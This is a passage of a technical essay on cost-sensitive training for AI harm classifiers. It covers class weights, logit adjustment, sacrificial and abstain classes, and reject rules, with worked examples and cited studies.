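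Menon and colleagues also build the offset into training. They subtract it from the rare class's logit when computing the loss, but not when the network makes predictions, so the network has to learn a higher logit to compensate. For a class weight of 20, the matching offset is log 20, or 3.0. If the network gives a hazardous example a probability of 0.9, the gradient on its logit is −0.1 in ordinary training. Subtracting the offset lowers that probability to 0.31 and changes the gradient to −0.69. A class weight of 20 would make it −2. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) describes the same effect, with rare classes getting larger gradients than common ones at equal logits.

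In theory, weights and offsets are interchangeable. Suppose a developer chooses a positive number δ_y for each class y, weights the loss on that class by δ_y/π_y, where π_y is the class's share of the data, and adds an offset of log(δ_k/δ_y) to the comparison with each other class k. Menon and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training this way minimises the balanced error whatever numbers the developer chooses. Setting every δ_y to 1 gives plain class weights, and setting each δ_y to π_y gives plain logit adjustment.

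They tested the two kinds of adjustment on image datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. With τ = 1, the balanced errors were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adjusted after training | Adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

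Adjusting during training was always slightly better than adjusting afterwards, which still gave between about 60% and 95% of the improvement without retraining. But with the best value of τ, adjusting afterwards lowered the error on CIFAR-10 to 19.1%, well below the training version's error. I expect a similar pattern for costs, though Menon and colleagues left unequal costs to future work.

With many classes, logit adjustment also seems to beat resampling. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a test of both on a 100-class dataset, alongside a new method of augmenting images. Resampling was 45.8% accurate overall and 18.2% accurate on the rarest classes, compared with 47.2% and 26.1% for logit adjustment. Combining the two raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%. Combining them is the double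 counting described above. Menon and colleagues warn against a version of it in which a developer adjusts the logits both during and after training.

The right offset also depends on what the network has learned. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) calculates the offset from the trained network's average output instead of from the class counts. This improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points for a dozen combinations of method and dataset. The gains are small, but they suggest that the base rate a network learns can differ from the one in its training set, so a developer should measure the learned rate.

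### One softmax or a separate score for each hazard

Everything so far assumes a softmax, in which the classes share a total probability of 1. Ho and Wookey point out that softmax cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. If the first class is correct, the outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same loss. The alternative is a separate sigmoid for each hazard, which estimates only the probability that the request belongs to that hazard. Its loss directly penalises any probability it gives to a request outside the hazard.

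The choice between a softmax and separate sigmoids matters when a developer puts a weight on only one of several hazards. Suppose a classifier gives a request probabilities of 0.05 for biological weapons, 0.25 for chemical weapons and 0.70 for harmless, and the developer flags chemical weapons above 0.23. The developer then retrains with a weight of 5 on biological weapons and flags them above 0.5. With a softmax, the probabilities become 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, so neither hazard reaches its threshold and the system no longer flags the request. With separate sigmoids, the probability of biological weapons also rises to 0.21, but that of chemical weapons stays at 0.25, so the system still flags the request.

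Separate sigmoids also suit requests that involve two hazards. A softmax has to divide the probability between them and might give each 0.5, while two sigmoids can both be close to 1.

However, each sigmoid is trained on far more examples outside its hazard than inside it. Ho and Wookey discuss a 2018 project that trained a network to predict hashtags for photos. Sigmoids should in theory have worked better because a photo can have several hashtags, but the softmax loss did. They suspect that with thousands of hashtags, each sigmoid could achieve a low loss by never predicting its own. This should be less of a problem for a harm classifier with half a dozen hazards, especially if the developer balances the training set.

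Hazards with separate outputs still affect each other if they share the network's lower layers, because a large weight on one hazard changes the features that the others rely on. Linear probes avoid this because they read the main model's activations without changing them.

### When weights fade

The equivalence between weights and thresholds assumes that the network has to get some training examples wrong, but large networks often don't. Once a network can separate the hazardous examples from all the harmless ones, it no longer has to accept errors on one group to avoid errors on the other, so the weight has no trade-off to adjust.

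Training doesn't stop at that point, since making every logit more extreme still lowers the loss. Let z be the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the other class's. For a confident example the loss is about e^(−z), and a weight of 20 makes it about 20e^(−z), or roughly e^(−(z − 3)). The weight therefore has the same effect as lowering z by 3, which is a large change when z is 2 but a small one after long training has pushed z to 30. For linear classifiers, theorists had already proved that training converges to the max-margin boundary, the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples on both sides. The position of that boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

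Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in realistic networks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 small photos, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), they had no clear effect. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 82% uses majority votes over nine runs.

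Giving 5% of the training images the wrong label did not change Byrd and Lipton's result. The true classes then overlapped, but the network could still fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

They found that the effect of weighting also faded in BERT, an early language model from Google, which they trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 epochs to settle, and developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. A guard model with similarly brief training probably keeps much of the effect of its class weight, but the developer can't calculate how much from the weight alone, because it depends on when training stops.

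Some training methods restore part of the weighting's effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, worked in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, presumably because it keeps the logits from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between layers, also helped, for reasons they couldn't establish. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't help. Byrd and Lipton complain that relying on the methods that helped makes the strength of the weighting depend on a setting unrelated to costs. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this assessment and says the effect is only partly restored.

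Discarding examples from one class changed the networks' predictions, but weighting the loss did not. This makes sense if only the locations of the examples matter, since discarding some removes points that determined the boundary. Repeating an example adds no new location, so the effect of oversampling should fade just as the effect of weighting does.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) supplied much of the missing theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They prove that, for a linear classifier and separable data, weights change how quickly training reaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving its value at 1,000 steps takes a million steps. When the classes overlap and no boundary can separate them, the weights do change the final boundary.

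In a harm classifier, whether the weight keeps its effect depends partly on the labels. If the training set contains the same question twice, labeled harmless when a vaccine researcher asked it and harmful when an attacker did, the network can't fit both labels and the weight keeps its effect. If the developer labels every question by a consistent written rule, a large network may fit all the labels, and the weight may then lose its effect. Xu and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to examples near the decision boundary, which speeds up training. In a harm classifier, those would be harmless requests that look hazardous and the hazardous requests they resemble.

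The effect of logit adjustment during training probably fades, as it does with class weights. When the network is already confidently correct on an example, subtracting log 20 from its margin z makes the loss about 20e^(−z), the same as a class weight of 20. An offset added after training doesn't fade, but it can be too small to change a decision, as when a network gives a request a logit of −30 and the offset adds only 3. The reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one has this problem.

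Volk and Singer instead update the loss weights during training, using held-out validation data. Between epochs, they group validation examples with similar scores and find the threshold that would have minimized the cost for each group. If the developer wants to use a threshold of 0.5 but 0.4 would have minimized the cost, they multiply the loss on that group's harmless examples by about 0.67. A network that fits its training set perfectly still makes errors on validation data, so the costs can still affect its training. Volk and Singer report lower costs than the alternatives on four datasets.

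### What weighting achieved and what it cost

Ho and Wookey ran a second experiment that resembles the problem of a rare hazard. They chose one digit as the target, kept 630 images of it, and mixed them with 63,000 images of other digits. A miss cost $2,000 and a false positive $100, a ratio of 20. They repeated this with 100 different datasets and got these averages:

| Training and threshold | Misses | False positives | Cost per image |
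|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, threshold 0.5 | 45.4 | 12.7 | $5.78 |
| Unweighted, threshold chosen for best F1 | 31.7 | 20.3 | $4.11 |
| Weighted | 16.1 | 127.2 | $2.81 |

Each test set contained about 158 target images. Weighting lowered the missed-detection rate from about 29% to 10% but raised the false-positive rate from 0.08% to 0.8%, adding about four false positives for each miss avoided.

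Ho and Wookey argue that weighting beats a threshold chosen after training because the whole network can adapt to the costs. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the threshold in the second row was chosen using the F1 score, which ignores the costs. They didn't include the fair comparison, an unweighted network with a threshold of 1/21.

A recent study of robots has a similar gap. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, simulated 2,000 journeys and trained classifiers to predict failures a few seconds ahead. The study assigned a cost of 1 to straying from the path and 5 to coming dangerously close to an obstacle, which gave the dangerous approaches 11 times the weight of normal driving.

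For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, weighting raised recall on the dangerous approaches from 85.1% to 98.5% and the false-positive rate from 14.3% to 33.3%. Moving the threshold of the unweighted classifier instead gave a recall of 91.8% and a false-positive rate of 23.7%. Weighting had the higher recall and moving the threshold had the lower false-positive rate, so these figures are not enough to determine which method has the better trade-off curve.

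Ferzana compared a simple weighting scheme with a more elaborate one that also took account of the robot's speed, its surroundings and the quality of its sensors. The elaborate scheme reached a recall of 99.8%, but with 49.9% false positives. For a fair comparison, Ferzana set both schemes to about 33% false positives. Recall was then 98.6% for the elaborate scheme and 98.4% for the simple one, so nearly all of the elaborate scheme's apparent advantage came from flagging more.

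The neural network gained much less from the costs. Its recall on dangerous approaches rose from 99.1% to 99.7% and its precision from 97.1% to 97.3%, which implies that false positives fell from about 2.3% to 2.1%. It had little room to improve. The software also didn't support weights for this network, so Ferzana repeated the costly examples instead. On recordings from a real robot, where the network's recall started at 88.5%, repeating examples changed none of its reported scores, while logistic regression's recall rose from 67.9% to 100%. Ferzana suspects that the network was too large for the small dataset, so the repeated examples didn't move its boundary, which is what one would expect from Byrd and Lipton's results.

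In a harder simulation, with real collisions at a cost of 25, catching the last few collisions produced many more false positives. Simple weighting raised collision recall from 85.0% to 96.6%, and false positives from 23.5% to 41.3%. The elaborate scheme caught 98.4% of collisions but flagged 79.9% of normal driving. Ferzana calls this defensible only if collisions are catastrophic compared with interruptions.

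### Weighting moments in a conversation

Class weights mostly move a classifier along its trade-off curve between missed detections and false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues found a different kind of weighting that gave their linear probe a better curve. The probe produces a score after every token so that the system can stop an answer partway through, but each training label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry question, but only one then turns to weapons. With ordinary cross-entropy at every token, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a probability of 0.5.

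To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each token t by

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σₛ e^(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's logit, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. A low temperature concentrates the loss on the moments that look most harmful, and a high one spreads it evenly.

Suppose a probe gives logits of −4, −4 and 2 at three points in a conversation, so the softmax weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. If the conversation is harmful, the evenly weighted loss is 2.7, mostly because the probe didn't flag the harmless opening. The softmax-weighted loss is only 0.15, because the probe did flag the harmful part. If the conversation is harmless, the one confident flag gives an evenly weighted loss of 0.72 and a softmax-weighted loss of 2.1. The higher loss is useful here because a single flag is enough to cut off an answer, however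 low the earlier logits were.

The weights have to depend on the sign of the logit as well as its size. Otherwise, the loss would again heavily penalize the probe for correctly classifying the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with high confidence.

Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe with neither averaging nor softmax weighting. Adding either one helped, and the standard probe, which used both, did best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. It also did better than a probe trained with a loss based on the highest score so far, which can be hard to train because only one token at a time affects the gradient. Averaging over 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far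 more.

Unlike most of the comparisons above, this one held false positives fixed. Every version refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the better results can't have come from flagging more of them. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on everyday chat can still differ on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because such requests are only a small part of everyday chat.

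## How sacrificial classes move errors

A developer can also shift a classifier's errors by changing its list of classes. If only one class matters, the developer can split everything else into several classes and ignore how well the classifier tells them apart. The added classes are called sacrificial classes. Amaral, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported in *Sacrificing overall classification quality to improve classification accuracy of well-sought classes* that this raised recall on the class of interest from about 3% to about 90%. Most of that gain probably reflects a badly trained baseline, but extra classes do change a classifier's decisions, and sometimes what it learns.

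### Finding the best recruiters

The data came from Share2Quit, a programme that rewarded smokers for recruiting friends and relatives to a quit-smoking website. Of the 1,643 participants, 1,379 recruited nobody. The rewards stopped after the seventh recruit, so 129 people recruited exactly seven and only six recruited more. Amaral and colleagues wanted to identify these 135 people so a programme with a limited budget could concentrate on participants like them.

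They had 69 features for each participant, including age, education and smoking habits. Their network had two hidden layers of 100 units and a softmax, and it predicted whichever class had the highest probability. They trained it on 800 people with ordinary cross-entropy, stopped when the loss on another 400 levelled off, and tested it on the remaining 443.

In the main experiment, the three classes were people with up to three recruits, four to six, and seven or more. The middle class had only 67 members. Amaral and colleagues ran this twice with different random splits of the data, then tried four other ways of dividing the participants. Their published percentages imply these counts for the class with the most recruits:

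| Classes, by number of recruits | Found in training data | Found in test data | False positives in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3, 4–6, 7+ (first run) | 58 of 64 | 32 of 36 | at most 14 |
| 0–3, 4–6, 7+ (second run) | 58 of 72 | 29 of 31 | at most 15 |
| 0–2, 3–4, 5+ | 34 of 81 | 25 of 55 | at most 19 |
| 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5+ | 50 of 94 | 24 of 41 | at most 24 |
| 0–3, 4+ | 43 of 92 | 15 of 54 | 7 |
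| 0–6, 7+ | 2 of 59 | 1 of 34 | 2 |

Only the last row has the same target as the main experiment. Test recall was 88.89% and 93.54% with three classes, but only 2.94% with two. Amaral and colleagues conclude that the extra class made the target easier to find, contrary to the common intuition that two classes are easier than three. They call their results preliminary and leave the explanation to future work.

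### Why the two-class network failed

The two-class network flagged three people out of 443. Its accuracy was 92.1%, slightly worse than the 92.3% it would have scored by flagging nobody. It also missed 57 of the 59 targets in its training data, which is strange for a network with about 17,000 parameters and only 800 training examples. An overfitted network would do well on its training data and badly on new people, but this one had barely learned to recognise the target.

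Networks trained on unbalanced data often go through such a stage. At the start, the network gives everyone a probability of about one half of being in the target class. The two-class training set has 741 people outside that class and 59 in it, so the network can reduce the loss fastest by lowering everyone's probability to about 7%, the target class's share of the data. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) derives this early bias towards the majority exactly for a simple linear network. In the experiments in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), recall on the rare class fell to 0% in the training data before it rose. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) offers a theory of both stages, in which the network fits the majority first and the minority later.

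If the validation loss levelled off during the first stage, the stopping rule would have ended training too soon. This is a guess, but it fits the third and fourth rows of the table, where the networks classified no members of the middle classes correctly, even in training. Recall on the target class in those rows was only 45% and 59%, so adding classes doesn't reliably make it high. Both runs with the original labels got past the first stage, so the extra class may have helped there, but two runs against one are too few to tell.

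The decision rule can't explain the gap on its own. With three classes, a class needs a probability of at least one third to be chosen, while with two it needs at least one half. If both networks had produced the same accurate probabilities, anyone flagged only by the three-class network would have a target probability between one third and one half, so fewer than half of these people should be targets. In the first run, the three-class network flagged at most 46 people, and 32 of them were targets. The two-class network flagged only three people in its test set, so its probabilities must have been much worse.

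The three-class network is evidence that the two-class problem was solvable. Treating its "0–3" and "4–6" predictions as "not a target" turns it into a two-class classifier with the same 32 correct detections. Although the paper's title suggests a sacrifice in overall quality, overall accuracy was higher with three classes than with two, at about 96%.

The jump from 3% to 90% is weak evidence for sacrificial classes because Amaral and colleagues did not train a two-class network properly for comparison, or try a class weight or a lower threshold on one. They would have needed to do both to show that the extra class helped, preferably with several two-class networks trained from different random starting points.

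### How extra classes lower the threshold

Sacrificial classes can still reduce misses when the system picks the most likely class, because they split the probability that a request is harmless across several classes. Suppose a classifier gives a request probabilities of 0.40 for the hazard, 0.35 for one harmless class and 0.25 for another. The system picks the hazard, although the request is 60% likely to be harmless. If the developer merges the two harmless classes, their combined probability is 0.60, and the system allows the request.

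Let p be the probability of the hazard, and suppose there are K classes in total. If the K − 1 harmless classes are equally likely, each has a probability of (1 − p)/(K − 1). The hazard wins when

p > (1 − p)/(K − 1), which simplifies to p > 1/K

The expected-cost rule gives the same threshold when a miss is K − 1 times as bad as a false positive. Three classes therefore imply a cost ratio of 2. A ratio of 20 would require 20 equally likely harmless classes, and the ratio of 6,250 from the earlier example would require 6,250.

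But the harmless classes are rarely equally likely. If s is the largest harmless class's share of the total harmless probability, the threshold is s/(1 + s). In the smoking data, 1,441 of the 1,508 people outside the target were in the lowest class. If a participant's answers didn't help distinguish between the two lower classes, s would be about 0.96 and the threshold about 49%, almost the same as with two classes.

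The threshold therefore varies from one request to the next, depending on how well the classifier can tell the harmless classes apart. Suppose a harm classifier has separate classes for vaccine research, farming and cooking. It gives one request probabilities of 0.30 for the hazard and 0.70 for vaccine research, and the system answers. It gives another 0.30 for the hazard, 0.25 for vaccine research, 0.25 for farming and 0.20 for cooking, and the system refuses, although both requests are equally likely to be hazardous. A request can fit several harmless classes well, as a question about cooking home-grown beans does, without being more suspicious. Caution about requests that fit no class well therefore does not always justify the second kind of refusal.

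This is a particular problem for near-misses. If the classifier splits its probability between the hazard and one kind of near-miss, the threshold stays at one half however many other classes the developer adds. Dividing the near-misses by topic doesn't help much, because the classifier can usually identify a request's topic and assigns nearly all the harmless probability to that topic's class.

The method works most predictably when the extra classes are meaningless. If the developer assigns each harmless training example at random to one of ten classes, the classifier can't tell the ten apart and ideally gives them equal probabilities. The threshold is then 1/11 for every request. The developer could have got the same decisions from a two-class network with the same threshold.

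During training, extra harmless classes don't push the hazard's logit up the way a class weight does. If the network assigns a harmless request a hazard probability of 0.4, the gradient on the hazard's logit is 0.4 whether the remaining 0.6 belongs to one class or is split among five. For a hazardous request with the same probability, the gradient is −0.6 in both cases. The extra classes directly affect misses only through the final choice of the most likely class. They have no such effect when each hazard has a separate sigmoid and a fixed threshold, because the harmless classes don't enter the decision.

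Rebalancing the training set can cancel the effect. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless examples, divides the harmless ones at random into four classes, and adds more harmless examples until each class has 1,000. The threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/5, but hazardous examples also fall from half of the training set to a fifth, which lowers the probability of hazard that the classifier assigns to every request. The two changes offset exactly, so an ideal classifier would flag the same requests as before.

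Adding extra harmless classes to a classifier trained with a class weight counts the costs twice, as does lowering its threshold. With a weight of 20 on the hazard and ten equally likely harmless classes, the classifier picks the hazard whenever the hazard's true probability is above 1 in 201.

### Splitting the hazard has the opposite effect

Harm classifiers more often have the reverse arrangement, with many harmful categories and a single harmless one. The harmless class can then be the most likely one even though the request is probably harmful, as an earlier example showed. The same can happen when a developer splits one hazard into subtypes, such as acquiring, growing and spreading a pathogen.

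With M equally likely hazard classes and one harmless class, the hazard wins only when

p/M > 1 − p, which simplifies to p > M/(M + 1)

With three subtypes the threshold is 75%, and with ten it is 91%. The expected-cost rule would give those thresholds if a false positive were three or ten times as bad as a miss, but for a dangerous hazard a miss is worse. If the harmless side is also split, into N equally likely classes, the threshold for M subtypes becomes M/(M + N), so a developer who splits both sides into the same number of classes returns the threshold to one half.

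The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the hazard's subtypes and apply a threshold to the total. The developer can keep the subtypes for reporting or for choosing which warning to show, without letting them affect whether the request gets through.

A related design gives disguised attacks their own class. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, studied image classifiers and images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Training a network to put an altered image in the same class as the original usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In their tests, up to 40% of altered images fooled the network whichever of four training methods they used, and they concluded that forcing both versions into one class was too strict. They therefore added a "dummy" class for each original class. The network can put an altered image of a cat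 in the dummy cat class, and the system then converts that prediction to "cat".

A simple version put all unaltered images in the original classes and all altered ones in the dummies, and it overfitted to the attack used in training. Wang and colleagues instead used soft labels, which divide the correct answer between an original class and its dummy in different proportions for altered and unaltered images. They report better accuracy on both kinds of image for all four training methods. A harm classifier could have one class for plain hazardous requests and another for jailbreaks, and flag requests in either. Its developer should add the two probabilities before deciding, because the classifier could otherwise split the probability of a half-disguised request between the two classes and let it through.

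### When finer labels teach a network more

Extra classes may also give the classifier a better trade-off curve. To separate vaccine research from farming, a network has to learn features that a two-class network could ignore, and some of these might help it recognise the hazard. Researchers have studied this mostly with images, under the name "label granularity". They train one network on broad labels and another on finer ones, then compare how well each predicts the broad labels.

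*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that a network trained with fine labels on 40% of the data could be more accurate on the broad classes than one trained with broad labels on all of it. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) also found that training first on fine labels helped, but only if the labels formed a meaningful hierarchy and matched the final task well.

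*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) explains the benefit with an example about cats and dogs. Ear shape distinguishes most cats from most dogs, so a network trained with only those two labels can reach a low loss by learning ear shape. It then fails on a close-up of fur. A network that has to recognise Persian cats and poodles must also learn about their fur, because within each breed the distinctive fur is as common as the ear shape.

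They prove this for a simple network and idealised data, in which each image contains some features common to its broad class and others specific to its subclass. Hard images lack the common features. Training with broad labels makes the error very small on easy images but leaves it large on hard ones, while training with fine labels makes it very small on both. The proof assumes that every label is correct, and it splits both broad classes into subclasses.

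In a harm classifier, an alarming word could correspond to ear shape, and a hard case could be a hazardous request that avoids such words. By this reasoning, splitting only the harmless class should mainly teach the network to recognise unusual harmless requests, which would reduce false positives. The network would need finer labels for the hazard to recognise unusual hazardous requests. Sacrificial classes don't divide the hazard class, so they may improve the less important side of the trade-off.

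Finer labels can also make a classifier worse. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) grouped the classes of eight-class image datasets into two broad classes of four. They trained some networks on the eight labels and others on the two. For the eight-label networks, they summed the probabilities within each broad class before measuring accuracy, so the comparison excludes the vote-splitting effect. On a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, fine labels gave higher accuracy when training examples were scarce and lower accuracy when they were plentiful. Three other image datasets and a dataset of forest types showed the same reversal. The differences were typically a few percentage points.

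The mathematics of the loss explains both outcomes. Suppose a vaccine question gets probabilities of 0.4 for the hazard, 0.3 for vaccine research and 0.3 for toxicology. With fine labels, the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. This is the sum of two parts:

- −log 0.6 = 0.51, the loss for not being certain that the question is harmless
- −log(0.3/0.6) = 0.69, the loss for not knowing which harmless class it belongs to

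More than half of the loss on this question therefore comes from a distinction the developer doesn't care about. This second part of the loss can stop the network from settling on a crude rule that happens to fit the training set when data are scarce, but it can use up capacity the network needs for the first part when data are plentiful. Pirovano and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, multiplying the second part by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 0, the network would train only on whether requests are hazardous.

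They found that the outcome also depends on which boundaries the network has to learn. If the task is to separate animals from vehicles, learning to tell cats from dogs is mostly wasted effort, and fine labels never helped in their test of this grouping. If the task is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network has to tell cats from dogs anyway, and fine labels consistently helped. They checked this explanation on artificial points arranged in concentric circles that alternated between two broad classes. When each circle was its own subclass, the fine and broad tasks needed exactly the same boundaries, and fine labels never made the result worse.

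The second grouping is closer to a harm classifier with paired classes. If a developer labels biological weapons, vaccine research, hacking and defensive security separately, most of the boundaries the classifier learns from the fine labels are ones it needs anyway, because it must distinguish weapons from vaccines and hacking from defence. Dividing ordinary requests into recipes, travel and homework looks more like dividing animals into cats and dogs. If a developer wants sacrificial classes to improve what the network learns, near-misses that correspond to particular hazards seem the best candidates.

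The evidence for this is still indirect. Most of the networks Pirovano and colleagues tested were small, and none were transformers, the architecture behind most guard models. In their tests of AlexNet, a larger image network, part of the pattern reversed when the network had very many parameters per training example.

A gain of a few percentage points in accuracy from finer labels is far too small to explain a rise in recall from 3% to 90%. Such a gain would be unsurprising in the smoking network, which also had many parameters for its data, about 22 per training example.

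A developer can use fine categories without training the classifier to predict them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, uses narrow subcategories of harm to generate varied training prompts and to find where the guard fails, but labels each prompt only as harmful or harmless. It points out that one can write a harmless counterpart to a harmful request only if the harmful category is narrow, such as questions about making a particular toxin, rather than broad, such as "violence". Combining narrow subcategories with two labels gives the network the harmless prompts it needs that closely resemble harmful ones, without splitting probability between subcategories.

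If nobody has defined subcategories, a clustering algorithm can create them. *AnyThreat* (2018), a study of detecting employees who misuse their access to company systems, divided normal behaviour into clusters and treated each cluster as a separate class.

### Comparing the curves

To find out which effect a sacrificial class has, a developer can train a two-class network and a network with the extra classes on the same examples, then compare their ROC curves. For the second network, the developer varies the threshold on the hazard's probability, which is equivalent to using the sum of the harmless classes' probabilities. If the curves coincide, the extra classes only moved the operating point, and changing the two-class network's threshold would have done the same. If the second curve is higher, the network learned something useful from the extra labels.

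The developer should train each network several times from different random starting points, and long enough to fit the rare class. The developer should also compare misses at the low false-positive rates a real product could tolerate, because two curves can have the same total area and still differ there. A separate curve for near-misses would show whether the finer labels help with the requests that cause most of the trouble.

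A single threshold on the hazard's probability is also the better decision rule. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule catches more hazardous requests at the same overall false-positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). Choosing the most likely of several classes can at best match this. That rule does worse when it flags a request with a hazard probability of 0.30 because the remaining probability is split among several harmless topics, but lets through another at 0.45 because one harmless topic is more likely.

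Amaral and colleagues published only predictions, so each of their networks gives one point instead of a curve. The two-class network found 2.9% of targets with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The first three-class run found 88.9% with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. Nobody knows how many targets the two-class network would have found at a threshold that allowed 3.4% false positives.

Malyshev and Bhat (2023) did run the full comparison in *Multi-class classification of Fermi-LAT sources with hierarchical class definition*. They used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to classify objects that emit gamma rays, such as pulsars and distant active galaxies. They had over 4,000 objects of known type and ten measurements for each, including position, brightness and variability. An algorithm grouped the 23 known types into two broad classes, then subdivided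 these in stages until there were six.

At each stage, they added up the subclass probabilities to recover those of the two broad classes. The resulting ROC curves were consistent with the curve from direct two-class training, given how much that curve varied over ten random splits of the data, so the finer classes neither helped nor hurt. This doesn't rule out a gain for neural networks, which learn shared features in a way random forests don't, but it shows that extra classes need not improve the curve.

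Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) ran the closest test on a harm classifier in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*. They fine-tuned a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, with prompts of the same class close together, and trained a classifier on those numbers. One version used a single label for all harmful prompts, while another divided them among 13 labels, such as harassment and privacy. On 1,037 test prompts, accuracy at telling safe from unsafe was 87.46% with two classes and 88.14% with all the categories. The difference is seven prompts, which is small enough to be chance.

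With one safe class and 13 harmful ones, choosing the highest score could have caused many misses. Overall accuracy shows no sign of this, perhaps because most harmful prompts clearly belonged to one category. But Zheng and colleagues don't report misses and false positives separately for the two versions, so a fall in one could have offset a rise in the other.

They also tried seven separate models, each trained to distinguish safe prompts from one harmful category, and flagged a prompt if any of the seven did. Accuracy fell to 84.67%. It rose to 88.04% when the seven detectors shared a language model trained on all the categories. Training on the categories together was clearly more accurate than training on each separately, but hardly more accurate than combining them into a single harmful class.

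### The relegation class in physics

Particle physicists have tried an extra class for a different purpose. They look for rare events (the signal) among much more common ones (the background). *Relegation classifier thoughts* (2019), a post on a physics research blog, proposed a network with a third class, "relegation", for events that are too hard to classify as either. Unlike the sacrificial classes above, this class has no examples of its own, so the network must learn which events to put there.

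The network's loss therefore includes the statistical significance of the selected events, S/√(S + B), where S is the number of signal events the physicist keeps and B is the number of background events. A selection with 100 signal and 300 background events has a significance of 5. If the network moves an ambiguous region with 20 of the signal events and 200 of the background events into the sacrificial class, the significance rises to about 6, but the physicist loses a fifth of the signal.

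A harm classifier can't ignore its difficult cases, because any hazardous request it ignores gets answered. It would have to send them to some other procedure, which would make the sacrificial class an abstain class.

The physicists also tested the idea against the kind of baseline missing from the smoking experiment. According to their work log, *GlueX Lambda SLD analysis* (2019), an early version of the network assigned no events to the relegation class. Once it worked, they compared it with two ordinary networks on an artificial dataset of two overlapping crescents. The relegation network achieved much higher significance than a network with a two-class softmax, but it was only about as good as a network with a single output and a well-chosen threshold, and its results varied more. If they had compared it only with the two-class softmax, the extra class would have looked like a large improvement.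 On particle-physics data, McCracken and George, in *Relegation classifier*, also report a significance "comparable to logistic regression".

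## Intermediate and abstain classes for borderline requests

Sacrificial classes only absorb errors, so the operator handles a request the same way whichever harmless class it is assigned to. An intermediate class gives the operator a third option besides answering and refusing, such as checking the request again. Whether this helps depends on the drawbacks of the third option.

### Chow's reject rule

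The basic theory of abstention comes from early work on character recognition. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and later derived the best rule for rejecting in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its prediction is at least the loss from abstaining.

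Suppose the penalty is 20 for a missed detection, 1 for a false positive and 0.3 for an abstention. If p is the probability that a request is hazardous, the expected penalty is 20p for answering and 1 − p for refusing. Answering has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 0.3/20, or 0.015, and refusing has the lowest when p is above 1 − 0.3, or 0.70. Between these thresholds, the classifier should abstain.

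With only two options, the developer would refuse above a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. With the option to abstain, they abstain on some requests they would have answered (those between 1.5% and 4.8%) and on many more they would have refused (those between 4.8% and 70%). At 4.8%, answering and refusing both have an expected cost of about 0.95. At any other probability, one of them costs less than that, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.95. If abstaining costs 0.9, it is worthwhile only between 4.5% and 10%.

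Many versions of the rule assume that all errors are equally bad. In the two-class case, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) abstains when p is between c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of abstaining and an error costs 1. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) similarly rejects an item when its highest class probability is too low. If c is 0.2, a request with a 5% chance of being hazardous gets an answer. Under the unequal costs above, that answer has an expected cost of 1, more than three times the cost of abstaining.

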